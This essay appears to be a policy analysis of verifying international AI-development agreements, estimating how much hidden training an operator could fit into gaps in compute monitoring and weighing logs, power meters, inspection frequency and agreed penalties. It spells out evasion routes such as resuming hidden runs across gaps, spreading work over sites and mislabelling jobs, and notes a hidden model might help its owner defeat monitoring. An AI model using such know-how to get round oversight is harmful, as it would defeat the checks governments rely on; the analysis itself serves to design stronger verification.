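Take a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the peak that Shavit assumed for an Nvidia H100. Accelerators in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 per cent of that peak. In 30 days they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 × 30 = 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. The calculation assumes that the whole site works on one hidden run without stopping, and that the operator has the code and data ready when the gap begins. Newer accelerators would do more.

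This much computing is enough to train a leading model in 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that the AI company Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning after the main training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers also run many experiments before they train such a model, so an operator starting from nothing would need more than one 30-day gap.

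Some models take more computing. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy the imaginary site for 87 days.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the imaginary site would reach in 2.9 days.

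### The same model for less computing

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly training becomes more efficient. They used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of capability. They then related a model's capability, C, to the number of operations in its training, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k shows how much capability rises with computing, and b stands for the quality of the training methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the computing needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of:

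e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, the 30-day run would take five days a year later, and 20 hours a year after that.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimating k requires groups of models that differ in size but share the same training methods, and only three groups, all from Meta's LLaMA series, had enough data.

| Models used to estimate k | Yearly gain in efficiency (95 per cent range) | Length of the 30-day run a year later |
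|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5 times (2 to 10) | 6 days (3 to 15) |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 7.5 days (3 to 30) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 1.5 days (14 hours to 4 days) |
| Average of all three | 6 times | 5 days |

The estimate also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, but many help large runs more. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. A cheat who used such methods to shrink a run would lose part of the benefit, so the estimate of five days may be too short.

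The operator also has to know the new methods. Plan A, a proposal for a monitored pause in AI development, would make such advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN thought Anthropic's disclosure undermined this reasoning, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Nesov answered that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has established.

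Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They think that monitoring the most advanced models could instead give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up. Rules on chip manufacturing, and perhaps on expensive experiments with new methods, could give them more time, but at a high economic cost.

Nuclear inspectors have a steadier target than AI inspectors would. By the rule of thumb for Yongbyon's reactor, 30 days at 20 megawatts produce at most 540 grams of plutonium, and that limit is the same a year later. If AI progress were sixfold a year, an AI inspectorate with a timeliness goal like the IAEA's would have to cut it to a sixth of its original length after one year.

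### Models left over from earlier gaps

An operator does not need 30 unmonitored days in a row, because training can restart from a saved snapshot. Suppose the imaginary site goes unmonitored for three days every month. In each gap the operator resumes the same hidden run and adds about 10²⁵ operations, so after a year the run has used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

If training methods also become six times as efficient over the year, at a steady rate, the later gaps are worth more than the earlier ones. Each month's work then counts for r = 6^(1/12) = 1.16 times as much as the previous month's. In terms of the methods available in the first month, the twelve gaps amount to:

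1.04 × 10²⁵ × (1 + r + r² + … + r¹¹) = 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That equals 93 days of training with the original methods, from 36 days without monitoring.

This assumes that the operator can apply each new method to a partly trained model. Nesov infers from published training curves that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue to train existing models instead of always starting over. Some methods require a different model design, however, and then the operator has to start again. The old model can still generate text for the new one to imitate, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the usual relation between computing and capability may not hold for them, so any saving from distillation would add to the sixfold gain. They did not measure that saving.

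A hidden model could also help its owner find better training methods. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of this research, even if training runs do not grow much. The model might help its owner cheat, too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build monitoring that can resist highly capable AI.

If inspectors cannot rule out a hidden model after one gap, they would have to assume when assessing the next gap that the operator may already have one. Diverted plutonium also accumulates, and someone who takes a kilogram in each of eight gaps ends up with a significant quantity, but the first kilogram does not make the second easier to produce. Enriched uranium is a closer comparison because it takes less work to enrich further. But each batch can be used this way only once, while a model can be the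 starting point for any number of others.

### Many sites with short gaps

Suppose an inspectorate monitors 50 such sites, and each is covered 99 per cent of the time. In a year this leaves:

50 × 365 × 0.01 = 182.5 uncovered site-days

If the operators used every uncovered hour, they could perform 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for six runs of 10²⁶.

An operator trying to hide a training run would get much less out of unplanned gaps than planned ones. The operator has to notice that monitoring has stopped, set aside the declared work, load the hidden run and remove the traces before monitoring resumes. Hardly any training would fit into a ten-minute gap, but most of a three-day gap would be usable. Inspectors therefore need to know the length of each gap as well as the total.

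If each of 50 sites has a 1 per cent chance of being uncovered on any day, and failures are independent, the chance that all 50 are covered is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Inspectors would then have at least one gap to explain on an average of 144 days a year.

A shared fault would be more dangerous. If one bad software update stopped the monitors at all 50 sites for 3.65 days, the yearly total would still be 182.5 site-days, but five million accelerators would be unmonitored at the same time. Together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in 14 hours. Slow links between sites would slow a single training run spread across all of them, although Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at distributed training.

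The 99 per cent figure could also mean that inspectors monitor all but 1 per cent of the accelerators. The 50,000 unmonitored accelerators could perform the same 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year without interruption, which would be far more useful to anyone cheating.

Baker and colleagues recognise that a state could stay below a limit at its declared sites and at its hidden ones, but exceed it in total. They therefore suggest setting the limit for each group at half the amount that would be a serious violation. If a state could also split a run of 10²⁶ operations evenly among 50 sites, the same logic would give a limit of 2 × 10²⁴ operations per site, or 14 hours' work.

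### Why computing may be easier to monitor

Hidden computing still needs hardware that few companies can make. According to Baker and colleagues, computing is the easiest AI resource to account for because the chips are specialised and take up a lot of space. Training data and algorithms, by contrast, fit on a small drive. A complete directory of accelerators, like the one Shavit proposed, would limit what a state could do at hidden sites.

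Data centres also use a lot of power. At up to 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and large sites often have their own substations. But an operator could spread the accelerators over smaller buildings to make them harder to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves because rogue data centres would be hard to find.

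Power cuts are a common cause of gaps in monitoring, but at a data centre these gaps are harmless because the accelerators lose power too. In a plutonium store, by contrast, somebody could take the plutonium while the cameras were off. Inspectors at a data centre would still have to confirm that no unmetered generator or hidden cable had kept the accelerators running.

Accelerators wear out and fall behind newer ones, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. A secret stock of accelerators would therefore become less useful for keeping up with the leading developers. But it would stay useful for reaching a fixed level of capability, because better training methods would let the same accelerators reach that level sooner.

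A model also has to be run before it can do anything. Serving millions of users takes large data centres, which inspectors could monitor. But a few copies might be enough for a narrower purpose, such as breaking into computer networks. One copy of a 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 25 H100 chips, which is too few for most monitoring proposals to cover.

### Logs that survive a lost link

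The cheapest remedy is a log that stays on site when the connection fails, like the IAEA's stored data in Ukraine. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the text a model processes for a month adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. Snapshots of training runs take more space. The same researchers suggest deleting sensitive data after perhaps a few days to protect users' privacy. If the link stayed down longer than that, the data would be gone before inspectors could read it, so the parties to an agreement would have to weigh privacy against the longest outage they want to cover.

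*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such a log could contain. For every job, a company would record the accelerator-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible, and for some jobs also the model and data. The company would also record whether a model's outputs are used in training, which could reveal distillation. It might publish its totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it says do not make AI more capable, and an outside auditor would check the report.

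Projects that use more computing would be more likely to be among the 30. If the company had mislabelled 10 per cent of this computing, the chance that at least one false project appears would be 96 per cent (1 − 0.9³⁰). At 2 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent. A reader would still have to recognise the project from its description.

Idle accelerators could cause false alarms. Companies keep spares, repair broken machines and install racks weeks before using them. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 per cent of the computing is idle. A careless but honest company might be unable to show that it was idle, and 7,000 accelerators at the imaginary site would seem unaccounted for.

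Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think further auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If all of that error concealed one training run, the run could use 6,000 accelerators at a single site, which would take 16 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Across 50 sites it could use 300,000, which would take ten days.

Accelerators could sign their own logs, which would make forgery harder. Developers have released a limited version of this as open-source software, but the hardware security it relies on has a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of this technology. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

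### Separate power and network measurements

A power meter is a weaker record than the log, but it could serve as a second record if it has its own storage and shares no software with the log. If the meter fails as rarely as the log, and independently of it, the 50 sites would have 1.8 site-days a year with no record, instead of 182.5.

To use such measurements, inspectors would compare the hours that the accelerators were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

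hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the accelerators reach, and inspectors have to estimate it. If they assume 50 per cent but an honest operator manages only 40, the declared work accounts for only 80 per cent of the hours, and the operator seems to be hiding the output of 20,000 accelerators. If the inspectors assume 40 per cent and the operator secretly reaches 50, it can finish the declared work in 80 per cent of the time and use the rest for a hidden run.

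Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, and could compare the pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. Nobody yet knows how well a cheating operator could imitate that expected pattern.

The smallest margins of error might require a sensor or a network tap on every accelerator, or millions of devices in total. One sensor per rack would cost less but leave a wider margin. Recording all the traffic between accelerators would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around them. Operators would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys, which could make the data easier to steal. Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices suit the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared share of computing matters less.

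Limiting the bandwidth between chips could offer some protection even while every monitor is off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow such limits so that operators could run existing models but not easily train large new ones. The limits would also hinder legitimate work that needs fast connections, and someone could rewire the site during a long gap in monitoring.

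### More frequent baselines

Frequent checks shorten unnoticed gaps in monitoring. If a monitor fails at a random moment and inspectors discover it only at their next visit, the gap lasts on average half the interval between visits.

| | Visits every 90 days | Visits every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average unnoticed gap | 45 days | 7 days |
| Operations possible at one site | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
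| Visits a year to 50 sites | About 200 | About 1,300 |
| False alarms a year, at 1 per cent of visits | 2 | 13 |

Baker and colleagues expect costs to rise roughly in proportion to the frequency of checks. Establishing a new baseline limits the next gap but doesn't show what happened during the previous one.

Inspectors would also have to update their estimate of how much computing a dangerous model needs. Developers usually keep such figures secret, so Anthropic's disclosure is a useful start. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company divides its computing among different uses, and describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems. All of this is voluntary and covers only one company. Kaplan has also published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures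 how well a model predicts text. Inspectors could use these figures to see how quickly training is improving, but they don't include gains from reinforcement learning.

### Consequences agreed in advance

An agreement could specify what happens after a gap of a given length, so that governments would not have to negotiate each time. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. They do not tie these to the length of a gap. For the imaginary site, with Anthropic's suggested threshold of 10²⁵ operations as the upper limit, a schedule might look like this:

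| Operations the gap could have hidden | Length of the gap | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²⁴ | Under 7 hours | The operator explains the cause |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 7 hours to 2.9 days | Inspectors investigate the site |
| Over 10²⁵ | Over 2.9 days | The accelerators stay off until inspectors have a new baseline |

After a year of sixfold progress, the two limits would fall to about 70 minutes and 12 hours.

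The schedule would also need a running total of gap time, or an operator could stay below the limits with many short gaps. But a site covered 99 per cent of the time loses 3.65 days of monitoring a year to ordinary faults, and would exceed the upper limit even if its operator did nothing wrong. Staying below it would require 99.2 per cent coverage in the first year and nearly 99.9 per cent in the second. Governments would have to pay for much more reliable equipment or accept regular shutdowns of sites whose operators are honest. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use, a shutdown would cost the site $4.8 million a day.

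A shutdown stops any hidden run at that site but does not remove a model that the operator has already trained and copied. It is also unclear whether a government would switch off its most valuable data centres because a meter had failed. The draft treaty notes that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. But the US government can close those producers down, and no inspectorate would have that power over a state.
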